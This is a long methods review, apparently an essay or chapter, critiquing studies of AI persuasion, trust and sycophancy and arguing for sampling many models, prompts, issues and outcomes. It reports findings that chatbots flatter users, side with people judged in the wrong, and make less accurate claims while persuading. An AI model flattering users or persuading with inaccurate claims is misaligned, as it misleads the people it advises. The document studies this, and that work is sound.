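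GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would probably solve this riddle, but they also give different replies to the same question. *AI Behavioral Science* proposes that studies of model behaviour report, at minimum, how many replies the researchers collected, how the replies varied, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Lowering the temperature makes replies more alike but not more typical of the chatbots people use, which may run at a higher setting.

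Researchers can replay saved conversations to separate the effect of a chatbot's text from the effect of interacting with it. Several new participants read a transcript of each live conversation. If they trust the chatbot as much as the people who talked to it did, the text alone may be enough to explain the trust. Having several readers per conversation also lets researchers estimate how much trust depends on the particular conversation. However, readers see answers to another person's questions, so any difference in trust between the two groups could arise partly because the answers are less relevant to the readers.

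Chance variation averages out over many conversations, but the effect of a change in the model does not, and a company can make such a change without telling anyone. In the experiments behind AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version shifted opinions by 8.6 percentage points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. A paper that named the model only as "GPT-4o" would not show which version it used, despite this difference of about three points.

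Researchers can often request a dated version of a model instead of the current one, and they should record that version along with the dates, settings and full prompts. *AI Behavioral Science* also recommends repeating a fixed set of test questions over time, so that an unannounced change shows up in the answers. Running all conditions at the same time gives further protection, because a change halfway through then affects the warm and neutral groups alike. Their comparison remains fair, although it averages over two versions of the model. If the researchers had tested the neutral chatbot in March and the warm one in April, an update between the two tests would be confounded with warmth.

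Once a company retires a model, records are not enough to rerun the study. Other researchers can reuse the prompts on a successor, but a different result could mean either that the original finding was a false positive or that the new model behaves differently. In this sense, findings about commercial models are what *AI Behavioral Science* calls "dated observations of a moving target". If the original researchers also repeat part of the study on a model whose files anyone can download and keep, later researchers can rerun that part. Later researchers can also use the saved conversations as transcripts, to at least test whether people still react to the same words in the same way.

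### Fixed messages compared with conversations

Researchers could use scripts and avoid most of these problems if people responded to a fixed text much as they do to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this for political persuasion. Some of their British participants read a 200-word message by an AI model, and others had a conversation in which the AI argued for the same kind of position. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that messages moved opinions by about 7 points and conversations by about 10.

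For the GPT-4.5 comparison, the researchers left out conversations with a version they had specially trained to persuade, because the ordinary version had written the messages. This was sensible because the two versions of GPT-4o differed about as much as a message and a conversation did.

Besides being interactive, the conversations took longer than the messages. They lasted nine minutes on average across the experiments, whereas most people can read 200 words in about a minute. They also let the AI make more factual claims, and its persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points with each additional claim. At that rate, a conversation would need roughly ten more claims than the message to explain a gap of 2.9 points. The average conversation across all the models contained 5.6 claims, so the number of claims probably doesn't explain the whole gap, unless GPT-4o made many more than average. Time,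 attention and replies to people's own objections could all have contributed.

Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in two U.S. experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against the view of any participant who had one, using a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn conversation full of arguments, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out people's own doubts. Most of these approaches shifted opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The argumentative conversation did about as well as the messages, and the interview often did worst.

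The two results may agree if conversation multiplies the effect of a message, but they disagree if it adds a fixed number of points. Suppose a GPT-4 message moved opinions by 3 points. If a conversation were 41% to 52% more persuasive, as in the British experiments, its advantage would be 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size. They can more confidently rule out an advantage of 3 points.

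Several other differences could also explain the gap, and the data are not enough to tell which ones do. The American conversations lasted a few minutes at most. They covered two divisive topics, on which people may be harder to persuade, while most of the British research covered hundreds. The models and opinion scales also differed. The American experiments therefore don't establish that a static message can generally stand in for a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues call their evidence for the advantage of conversation conclusive, which is reasonable for their models and format, but it is weak evidence about brief exchanges.

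Comparisons across separate experiments are even weaker evidence. Before their live experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 862 people read a news article about a medical chatbot. One version included a paragraph about its machine-like precision, another included one about its human-like manner, and a third included neither. The machine-like paragraph raised trust, but in the live experiment trust did not differ reliably between Kai and InfoBot, although people reported feeling more personally connected to Kai. The researchers conclude that reading about AI leads people to evaluate it as a precise machine, while talking to it leads them to evaluate it as a social partner.

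Their trust ratings do not show such a change. The result for the article compares the machine-like version with one that had neither paragraph, and the live experiment had no equivalent of the version with neither. In the published estimates for the article, trust was lower with human-like than with machine-like wording, by 0.20 points when the article stressed the risks of AI and by 0.12 points when it stressed the benefits. In the live experiment, where participants first read a different article, trust was 0.15 points lower with Kai after an article about risks and 0.19 points lower after one about benefits. All four differences are small and in the same direction.

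The topic also changed, from medical questions to brain-computer interfaces, and the cues changed from a paragraph to a name, a picture and a writing style. In both experiments, Silva Luna and colleagues asked about trust in AI systems that provide scientific information rather than in the particular chatbot, so people could have trusted InfoBot more than Kai without changing their opinion of such systems in general. The feeling of connection did concern the chatbot itself, but it could be measured only in the live experiment, so it can't show a difference between formats either.

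A fair test would randomly assign people to both a persona and a format within one experiment. This takes more participants than one might expect because it compares two differences. With 1,000 people in four equal groups and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error for the effect of warmth is 0.076. The standard error for the difference between its effects in the two formats is twice as large, so that difference would have to be about 0.43 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

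### What scripts do better

Some studies need exact control over what the AI says. *The Decision to Verify*, for example, depended on deliberately wrong answers. A live model told to give wrong answers may refuse, make a different mistake for each person, or correct itself when someone objects, so participants would not all face the same test. A study of flattery may likewise need to give everyone the same compliment.

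Scripts also make it safer to study harmful content. The chat software by Bermudez Schettino and colleagues has no content filter and relies on the model provider's safeguards. They advise researchers to test the system prompt with hostile messages, review conversations during the study, and prepare support contacts for sensitive topics. A review may still come too late to protect the participant, whereas a doctor can check every sentence of a script beforehand. Wrong advice about a fictional patient's chest pain is also less dangerous than wrong advice about a participant's own, if the researchers correct it afterwards.

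Another team can rerun the same script in ten years, when the model that might have written it is no longer available. If that team got a different result, there would be fewer possible explanations, although people's experience with AI would have changed.

Researchers can combine some of the advantages of both methods by turning live conversations into scripts. They might collect 200 conversations from several models and prompts, draw 40 at random, and show each to 25 people. The wording of each conversation is then fixed, and the sample still includes different systems. Researchers need to select the conversations carefully, because if they discard every one in which a chatbot gave bad advice, their results will describe people's trust in more accurate chatbots than the ones they sampled.

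## Persuasion results across models, prompts and issues

Some political persuasion researchers already sample models, prompts and issues much as the £10,000 design proposes for trust. One of their main findings is that an AI is most persuasive when its system prompt tells it to include a lot of information. Researchers have since tried this approach with other models, issues and outcomes, and it has not always helped.

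### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues. In the persuasive conversations, a model argued for a set position on one issue and followed one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The plain prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others prescribed a technique, such as storytelling, moral reframing (fitting the argument to the listener's own values) or presenting lots of facts and evidence. The last described all the techniques and let the model choose.

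The plain prompt moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale and the information prompt by 10.6, a gain of 2.3 points (1.8 to 2.8), or 27%. The next-best prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.4 points. Moral reframing did worse than the plain prompt, as did deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

Prompts that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts, despite tens of thousands of conversations. The experiments used only one prompt per technique, so they didn't sample different ways of asking for information. Claims were also less accurate under the information prompt. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

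The published methods describe an ordinary regression that adjusts for people's initial opinions but has no term for the issue. This omission matters little here because, after a first round of conversations on ten issues, the researchers drew each participant's issue from a list of 697, and any issue could come up with any prompt. Suppose the information prompt's advantage varied between issues with a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points, more than its average size. Across 697 issues, this variation would add a component of 3/√697, or 0.11 points, to the sampling error, raising the standard error from 0.23 to 0.26. The component would be 2.1 points across two issues, so omitting the issue term could badly distort a result based on only two or three.

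The study did not test every model on every issue. The first round compared thirteen models on the ten issues, and at least ten of those models were never tested on any others. Among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion. Among commercial models, which companies train in their own ways, size had no reliable effect.

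The two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 and 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. The standard deviation of these four results is about 1.4 points. The earlier calculations about single chatbots lacked this kind of estimate, although this one concerns persuasion rather than trust. With only four models, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.3 points. If it is 1.4, two randomly chosen models would typically differ by about 2 points, nearly as much as the information prompt adds.

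In these experiments, the gain from the information prompt was larger for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o than for the older GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than ten under the other prompts.

### What the referees asked for

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to the published referee reports, the first version of the paper covered only the United States, with 2,306 people in the presidential experiment and 501 in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics.

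One referee wanted a thorough comparison of models "if the goal is to generalize to LLMs as a class of technology", and suggested that the authors could otherwise present their results as applying only to certain models. The referee also asked for other prompts, because the authors had carefully written the persuasive instructions themselves. Both requests raise the stimulus sampling problem that Wells and Windschitl described.

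In reply, Lin and colleagues added the Canadian experiment, with three models, and the Polish one, with two. The models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness in either country. In Poland they also tested a prompt without advice on how to persuade. It did 1.8 points worse than the detailed prompt, with an interval from 6.3 points worse to 2.7 points better. They concluded that this evidence demonstrates generalizability.

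That is too strong, because the interval is consistent with a loss of 6 points, and one referee read the whole effect in Canada and Poland as around 10. The two Polish prompts also produced similar conversations, except that the detailed one led to more storytelling. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a very different prompt would do.

Models may differ substantially even when a study finds no significant difference between two or three of them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), no two of the five models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests, but when the models promoted products subtly, the share of participants who chose a sponsored product ranged from 28.7% with one model to 50.6% with another.

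The reply is more convincing about accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared opening replies from twelve models and found that accuracy varied substantially, but that the pro-Trump version was consistently less accurate than the pro-Harris version.

The effects seem to have varied more by election than by model. According to the reply, they were two to three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the American presidential race. Lin and colleagues suggest that further facts had less effect on Americans because they had already heard so much about Trump, and they warn against generalizing from American presidential politics.

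The new experiments also tested whether facts matter by forbidding the AI to use them. It mostly told stories instead, and it became significantly less persuasive in both countries. But the prompt also ruled out rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking, so some of the loss could have come from making the chatbot worse at arguing in general. Another referee called these restrictions "extremely lobotomizing", but accepted the article after a further revision.

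Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that the standard instructions already told the AI to be fact-based. The experiments therefore suggest that removing facts makes the AI less persuasive, but they didn't test whether an AI that already uses facts would benefit from more.

### The same prompt with newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the information prompt from the British experiments with a plain one. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States, but on only two issues: raising the federal minimum wage to $15 and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges.

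In Study 1 (August 2025), the AI always argued against the higher minimum wage or for the lower tuition. In Study 2 (November 2025), it argued against the participant's existing view. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and Chen and colleagues also converted these answers to a yes-or-no measure of support.

On the yes-or-no measure, the information prompt made little difference on average. In Study 1 it moved 13.9% of participants on the minimum wage, and the plain prompt moved 13.3%. On tuition, the figures were 19.6% and 21.0%. But the results differed greatly between models. The first two columns of figures below show the effect of each prompt in percentage points. The last column converts the results on the five-point scale to a 100-point scale for easier comparison with the British results.

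| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference | Difference on the full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 | −2.4 |
| Grok 4 (Study 1) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 | −5.9 |
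| Grok 4 (Study 2) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 | +4.3 |

In Study 2, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. A researcher who tested only GPT-5 would have concluded that the information prompt makes models less persuasive, while one who tested only Claude would have confirmed the British finding.

The losses for the two GPT models are unlikely to be due to chance. The information prompt made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive on both issues, on the yes-or-no measure and on the full scale. For GPT-5, this held in both directions of argument.

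### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how opinions were measured. A yes-or-no measure misses anyone who moves from strong to mild opposition. On the full scale, the information prompt's average gain was about 0.9 points in each study, and Gemini 3's result changed from a loss to a gain. Without the GPT models, the average gains would be 2.0 and 3.1 points, on either side of the British figure of 2.3. The disagreement therefore lies with the GPT models, but that doesn't justify excluding them, since nobody would have known to do so beforehand.

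Chen and colleagues think the difference in models is a likely explanation, and their results show that models matter. But a model's developer is a poor predictor of how the model will respond to the prompt. In the British experiments, the largest gains came from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

The petition experiments also make it doubtful that models are the whole explanation. In September 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used five models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which Chen and colleagues had used a month earlier. An information prompt raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mixture of other prompts. But if those other prompts were worse on average than simply telling a model to be persuasive, the information prompt would have a smaller advantage over that simple instruction.

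Two issues are also too few to establish a prompt's average effect across issues. With the τ of 3 points assumed earlier, a true average gain of 2.3 points could easily come out as 0.9 on a particular pair of issues. The information prompt's effect did depend on the issue for at least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt increased that model's persuasion by 6 to 9 percentage points on the minimum wage but reduced it by 1 to 2 on tuition, with the exact amounts depending on which side the AI took.

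The country changed along with the issues, so their effects cannot be separated. The time allowed also differed. Chen and colleagues moved participants on after 500 seconds, while the average British conversation lasted nine minutes. A time limit might matter most for a model that writes a lot, such as GPT-5, which wrote 1,096 words in a typical conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models in Study 2. This is speculative, since nobody varied the time limit.

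Finally, the same prompt may produce very different conversations. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) complain that most studies treat the model as "a stable, uniform stimulus". For Study 2, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten techniques. With GPT-5, the information prompt raised the rating for using sources and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8 and made the model hedge more. It lowered the rating for asking about the participant's own situation from 4.0 to 2.8, and for suggesting political action from 1.8 to 1.2. With Claude, the rating for asking about the participant's situation fell only from 3.8 to 3.5.

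Suggestions for action were the most strongly linked to persuasion. Each extra point on that rating was associated with 0.38 more points of change on the five-point opinion scale. At that rate, GPT-5's 0.6-point drop on the rating would account for almost all of its lost persuasiveness. The match may be a coincidence, because a chatbot may suggest calling a politician only after someone already agrees with it. Claude and Grok also made fewer such suggestions under the information prompt, yet they became more persuasive. Nobody can check this for GPT-4.1, because a technical fault prevented its conversations from being saved.

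The information prompt probably does help most models change opinions, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it will help any particular new one.

### One advertisement per issue

Chen and colleagues also concluded that AI models outperform standard campaign advertisements. In Study 1, they compared four models with advertisements but used only one advertisement for each issue.

The 43-second video advertisement about tuition raised support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the four models. The advertisement about the minimum wage appeared as a blank page because of a technical problem. Chen and colleagues therefore counted the people who should have seen it as part of the control group, and took an estimate from their earlier experiment with a similar advertisement. The effect in that experiment was 9.7 points, but reweighting it to match the new participants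 reduced it to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for AI. The adjustment nearly doubled the AI's lead, from 3.9 to 7.7 points. Study 2 had no advertisements.

The comparison on tuition is good evidence that these models were more persuasive than this video when researchers paid people to attend to both, but much weaker evidence about campaign advertisements in general. The lead of 6.8 points has a standard error of about 1.6 if we count only variation among participants. Advertisements on this issue may also differ in their effects, and researchers can't estimate that variation from one video. If its standard deviation is above roughly 3 points, the lead is no longer statistically significant.

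A better test would show each participant one of, say, twenty advertisements per issue. The researchers would also have to choose between typical advertisements and the ones that campaigns spend most on, since an AI might beat the average advertisement but not the best.

### Signing a petition

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show why studies need to vary the outcome as well as the stimuli. The two studies each used eight real petitions, with ten different petitions across both, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. None called for lower taxes or tougher policing, so even this varied set represents only some kinds of politics.

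In the first study, a third of the persuasive conversations used a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. With roughly eleven people per prompt, the researchers could not tell which prompts worked best, but the average across prompts did not depend on any one wording. Each information prompt had a fixed text.

The researchers' mixed model allows the signing rate to vary between petitions, but not the AI's effect on signing. This hardly matters for the main result. With eight petitions, the first study's increase of 12.8 percentage points would remain significant unless the standard deviation of the effect between petitions reached about 15 points. The researchers describe the effects as fairly consistent.

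The effect on fundraising in the same study was less robust. Participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times on average (p = 0.015). This effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Losing an eighth of the participants would not have caused this by itself, so the effect must have been smaller for the other seven petitions. The results from the eight petitions therefore support a general claim about signing but not about clicking.

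Generalizing across outcomes is a separate problem. The information prompt was among the best of the eight strategies for opinions but the worst for signatures. In the second study it increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Its last place may be partly due to chance, because in the first study it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts. In both studies, however, its advantage for opinions did not carry over to signatures.

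One reason may be that opinion change and signing depend on different people. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. New facts may persuade sceptics, while supporters may only need encouragement to sign. If the researchers had measured only opinions, testing the information prompt on another 700 issues would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, measuring donations as well would not show whether the results hold for other petitions.

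### Variation between studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined twelve estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But I², the share of variation between the estimates that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76%. These figures imply a standard deviation of true effects (τ) of roughly 0.11 and a 95% prediction interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. AI and people may be equally persuasive on average, but either could have a modest advantage in a new study.

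The meta-analysis cannot show which models or formats cause the variation. All five estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came from single messages, and all three for Claude came from conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues compared models alone, the GPT-3 family looked slightly less persuasive than the GPT-4 family, but when they adjusted for format and topic, it looked significantly more persuasive. They warn that a statistical model with so many factors and only twelve estimates may be fitting noise.

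Variation can be just as large within one study. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chen and colleagues report an average effect of 18.7 percentage points and a variance that implies a τ of 10 points across the four combinations of issue and direction. A prediction interval for a fifth combination runs from about −17 to 54 points. Claude is unlikely to push people away from its position by 17 points, but four combinations are too few to rule that out statistically. They are also too few to support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a model's persuasive ability generalizes across issues. Even among these four, GPT-5 did better than Claude when arguing against lower tuition for immigrants.

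Relative effects may carry over to new issues better than effects measured in points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that AI can be prompted to persuade. It reports two experiments with 3,208 American participants in total, one on housing policy and the other on fifteen political questions. Without the warning, opinions moved towards the AI's position by an average of 8.4 points, but the interval runs from 0.5 to 16.3 because the change varied widely between issues and studies. Some of that movement may not be persuasion, since the AI usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again.

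The warning reduced the change by 48%, with a much narrower interval of 37% to 60%. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in this percentage between topics, but the second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each condition, so the test could have missed large differences.

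## Flattering AI advice, tested in four scenarios and in thirty

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which side the AI would argue, but when people ask an AI for advice, it often takes their side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted, and many researchers expect it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on this. In one, a flattering AI made people surer they were right, and they trusted it more. In the other, AI advice moved people away from their first leaning even though it was flattering, and people did not want more flattery than they already got.

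### Four dilemmas and 800 real conflicts

The first study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), began by testing eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

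Two vignette studies followed, with 804 and 801 Americans. Each participant read one of four dilemmas, imagined being the person who wrote it, and read a fixed reply. In one dilemma, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering hosted by his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. The flattering reply told him he was not in the wrong, and the other told him he was. In a third study, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

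The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering AI, and includes 95% confidence intervals for the two main outcomes. Participants rated those outcomes from 1 to 7 and trust from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Live study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
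| Trust in the AI's ability | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them. When they wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

According to their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues took the dilemmas from four posts where Reddit users had condemned the writer but GPT-4o had excused them. They used GPT-4o's excuse as the flattering reply, and for the other reply they had GPT-4o argue the Reddit users' case in the same style. This is a sensible way to find cases where flattery could do harm, but the results describe only such cases. They don't cover people who ask an AI about a conflict in which they did nothing wrong but blame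 themselves.

Four dilemmas are also a small sample. The preprint's regressions with a term for each dilemma let average ratings differ between dilemmas but assume that flattery has the same effect in all of them. By the method used earlier for ten medical scenarios, the first study's effect on feeling in the right would lose significance if its standard deviation between dilemmas (τ) were above about 1.3 points, and the effect on willingness to repair would do so above about 0.8. The trust effects in that study would lose significance if they varied even slightly between dilemmas. The second vignette study reused replies from the first, so it added participants but no new dilemmas.

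### A comparison with condemnation

In the live study, the system prompt for the flattering version told GPT-4o to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The comparison prompt told it to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Both prompts also told it to be polite.

The effects are therefore differences between telling people they were right and telling them they were wrong. Suppose people would rate themselves 4.3 without advice. A flattering AI that raised this to 5.3 and a condemning one that lowered it to 3.3 would produce a difference of 2 points. So would a flattering AI that had no effect and a condemning one that lowered the rating to 2.3. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which is a good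 reason not to rely on such replies. A group that got no advice would have avoided this problem.

The flattering version was closer than the condemning one to the models people use. The researchers gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the live conversations up to each turn and had them write the next reply. These replies approved of users' actions about as often as the flattering version's did.

The smaller effects in the live study are weak evidence that flattery works less well in conversation than on the page, because the study changed much more than the format. Participants judged their own behaviour instead of a stranger's, and they knew the other person. They had eight rounds of conversation instead of one reply, and the model wrote new text for each participant. To take part, people also had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four mild, ambiguous examples, such as leaving a sibling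 out of a party, and 881 of the 1,713 people recruited did not qualify. Nobody had judged these conflicts independently, so it is unclear how many participants were wrong to think they were in the right.

The published averages and percentages allow a rough reconstruction of each group's ratings. People who got flattering replies felt about equally in the right in all three studies, averaging 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2. People the AI condemned averaged 3.3 and 3.6 in the vignette studies but 4.2 in the live one, which accounts for most of the smaller live effect. They may have resisted criticism of their own behaviour or had less to feel guilty about. For willingness to repair, the condemned groups all averaged about 5, while the flattered group was higher in the live study (4.4) than in the vignettes (3.7 and 3.9). No single difference between the vignettes and a live conversation obviously explains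 both patterns.

The live study sampled conflicts well, since 800 people brought 800 different ones, but it used only one model, with one system prompt per condition.

### Thirty decisions and a group without advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, took 30 decision tasks from an earlier economics study, leaving out only one, so they could not pick tasks to suit their hypothesis. The tasks include estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a bank account and a stock fund, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

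About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of the tasks, chosen at random. In each one, the participant:

1. read the problem and answered two questions to show they had understood it;
2. said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount";
3. went straight to the decision, or first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one;
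4. made the final decision, usually with real money at stake.

The two chatbots' system prompts differed by one sentence, which told the second to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. A language model checked every conversation against a list of 201 arguments. By its count, 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. Human raters agreed with the model's classifications 79% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another.

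The main outcome is the gap between the final choices of people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. If flattery pushes people further the way they were leaning, the gap should grow. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged, with a reduction of 0.03 that chance could easily explain. Sycophancy therefore removed the benefit of ordinary advice, which brought people's choices closer together, but it did not widen the gap.

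This result surprised researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly reached through mailing lists in economics, psychology and computing, and 82% predicted that the gap would grow if the chatbot was sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann note that asking about sycophancy first may have encouraged that answer.

The 0.22 reduction is probably an overestimate. Three of the tasks had only two options, so someone who already leaned towards voting, for example, could only keep that choice or drop it. Any change of mind, even a random one, then tends to bring the groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with how certain people were about them, the reduction fell to between 0.13 and 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

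### How much the tasks varied

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. In ten, the reduction was statistically significant by a lenient standard (p below 0.10). The gap grew significantly by the same standard in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee.

Each task had only about 340 people in the two conditions being compared, so its estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. If the true reduction were 0.21 in every task, we would expect the gap to shrink in about 26 of the 30 tasks, and significantly in about eight. The results are close to that, so they don't show that AI advice worked in ten tasks and failed in twenty. They give little reason to think the effect differs greatly between tasks, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

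Conlon and Schwardmann treated the tasks as fixed effects and adjusted the standard errors only for each person making several decisions, so their intervals apply only to new people facing the same 30 tasks. Treating the tasks as a sample would probably not change the conclusion, because there are so many of them. If τ were 0.2, the standard error would rise from 0.036 to about 0.051, and the interval for the average reduction would run from 0.10 to 0.31. With the more cautious scoring of the two-option tasks, it would run from about 0.03 to 0.24. With the same τ, a prediction interval for one new task of the same kind would be much wider, from a reduction of about 0.6 to an increase of 0.2.

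A mixed model could not extend the result to quarrels between relatives, because none of the 30 tasks resembles one. The closest are the eight that Conlon and Schwardmann class as moral, such as sharing money with a stranger. In these, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07, which is not statistically significant, compared with 0.16 in the other 22. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.30).

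### Placing one chatbot among 102 others

The result would matter less if the ordinary chatbot had been unusually frank, so Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with 102 other models from 17 companies. They sent each model the same system prompt and 60 standard opening messages, one for each combination of task and leaning, and counted the supporting and opposing arguments in each first reply.

All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the flattering version. Sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024.

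This method shows how typical a stimulus is without needing participants, but few studies of trust in AI include anything like it. However, it covers only first replies to economic questions, and it measures what the models write rather than how people respond. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the effects should carry over, since tasks with more supportive first replies showed less movement away from people's leanings. Their results for two models give some reason for caution. Both models reduced the gap by similar amounts with the ordinary prompt, but with the flattering prompt GPT-4o still reduced it by 0.09 while GPT-5.2 did not, and the difference between them was significant.

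### Whether people trust a flatterer

The two studies seem to conflict most directly over whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on five-point scales. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later task, a choice that sometimes took effect. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They are evidence against strong demand for more flattery, but only weak evidence that people dislike it.

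Both findings can be true because they concern different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI about as flattering as today's with one that condemned people, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a similar baseline with a more flattering AI. People may dislike an AI that always disagrees and gain nothing from one that agrees more than usual.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one with no special persona, one with an objective persona that put accuracy before agreement, and two with sycophantic personas. In one study, 200 people discussed policy topics with the model, such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people got its feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three,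 and as less trustworthy than the version without a persona. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the one without a persona.

This fits the explanation, but each study had about 50 people per persona, so it could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation. Sycophancy might still have raised or lowered trust by less than that.

How a chatbot agrees with people also seems to matter. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang had 224 people talk to a chatbot that either paid compliments or stayed neutral, and either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. Adapting raised trust when the chatbot was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary. People may take plain agreement as an independent opinion but recognize agreement that comes with praise as insincere.

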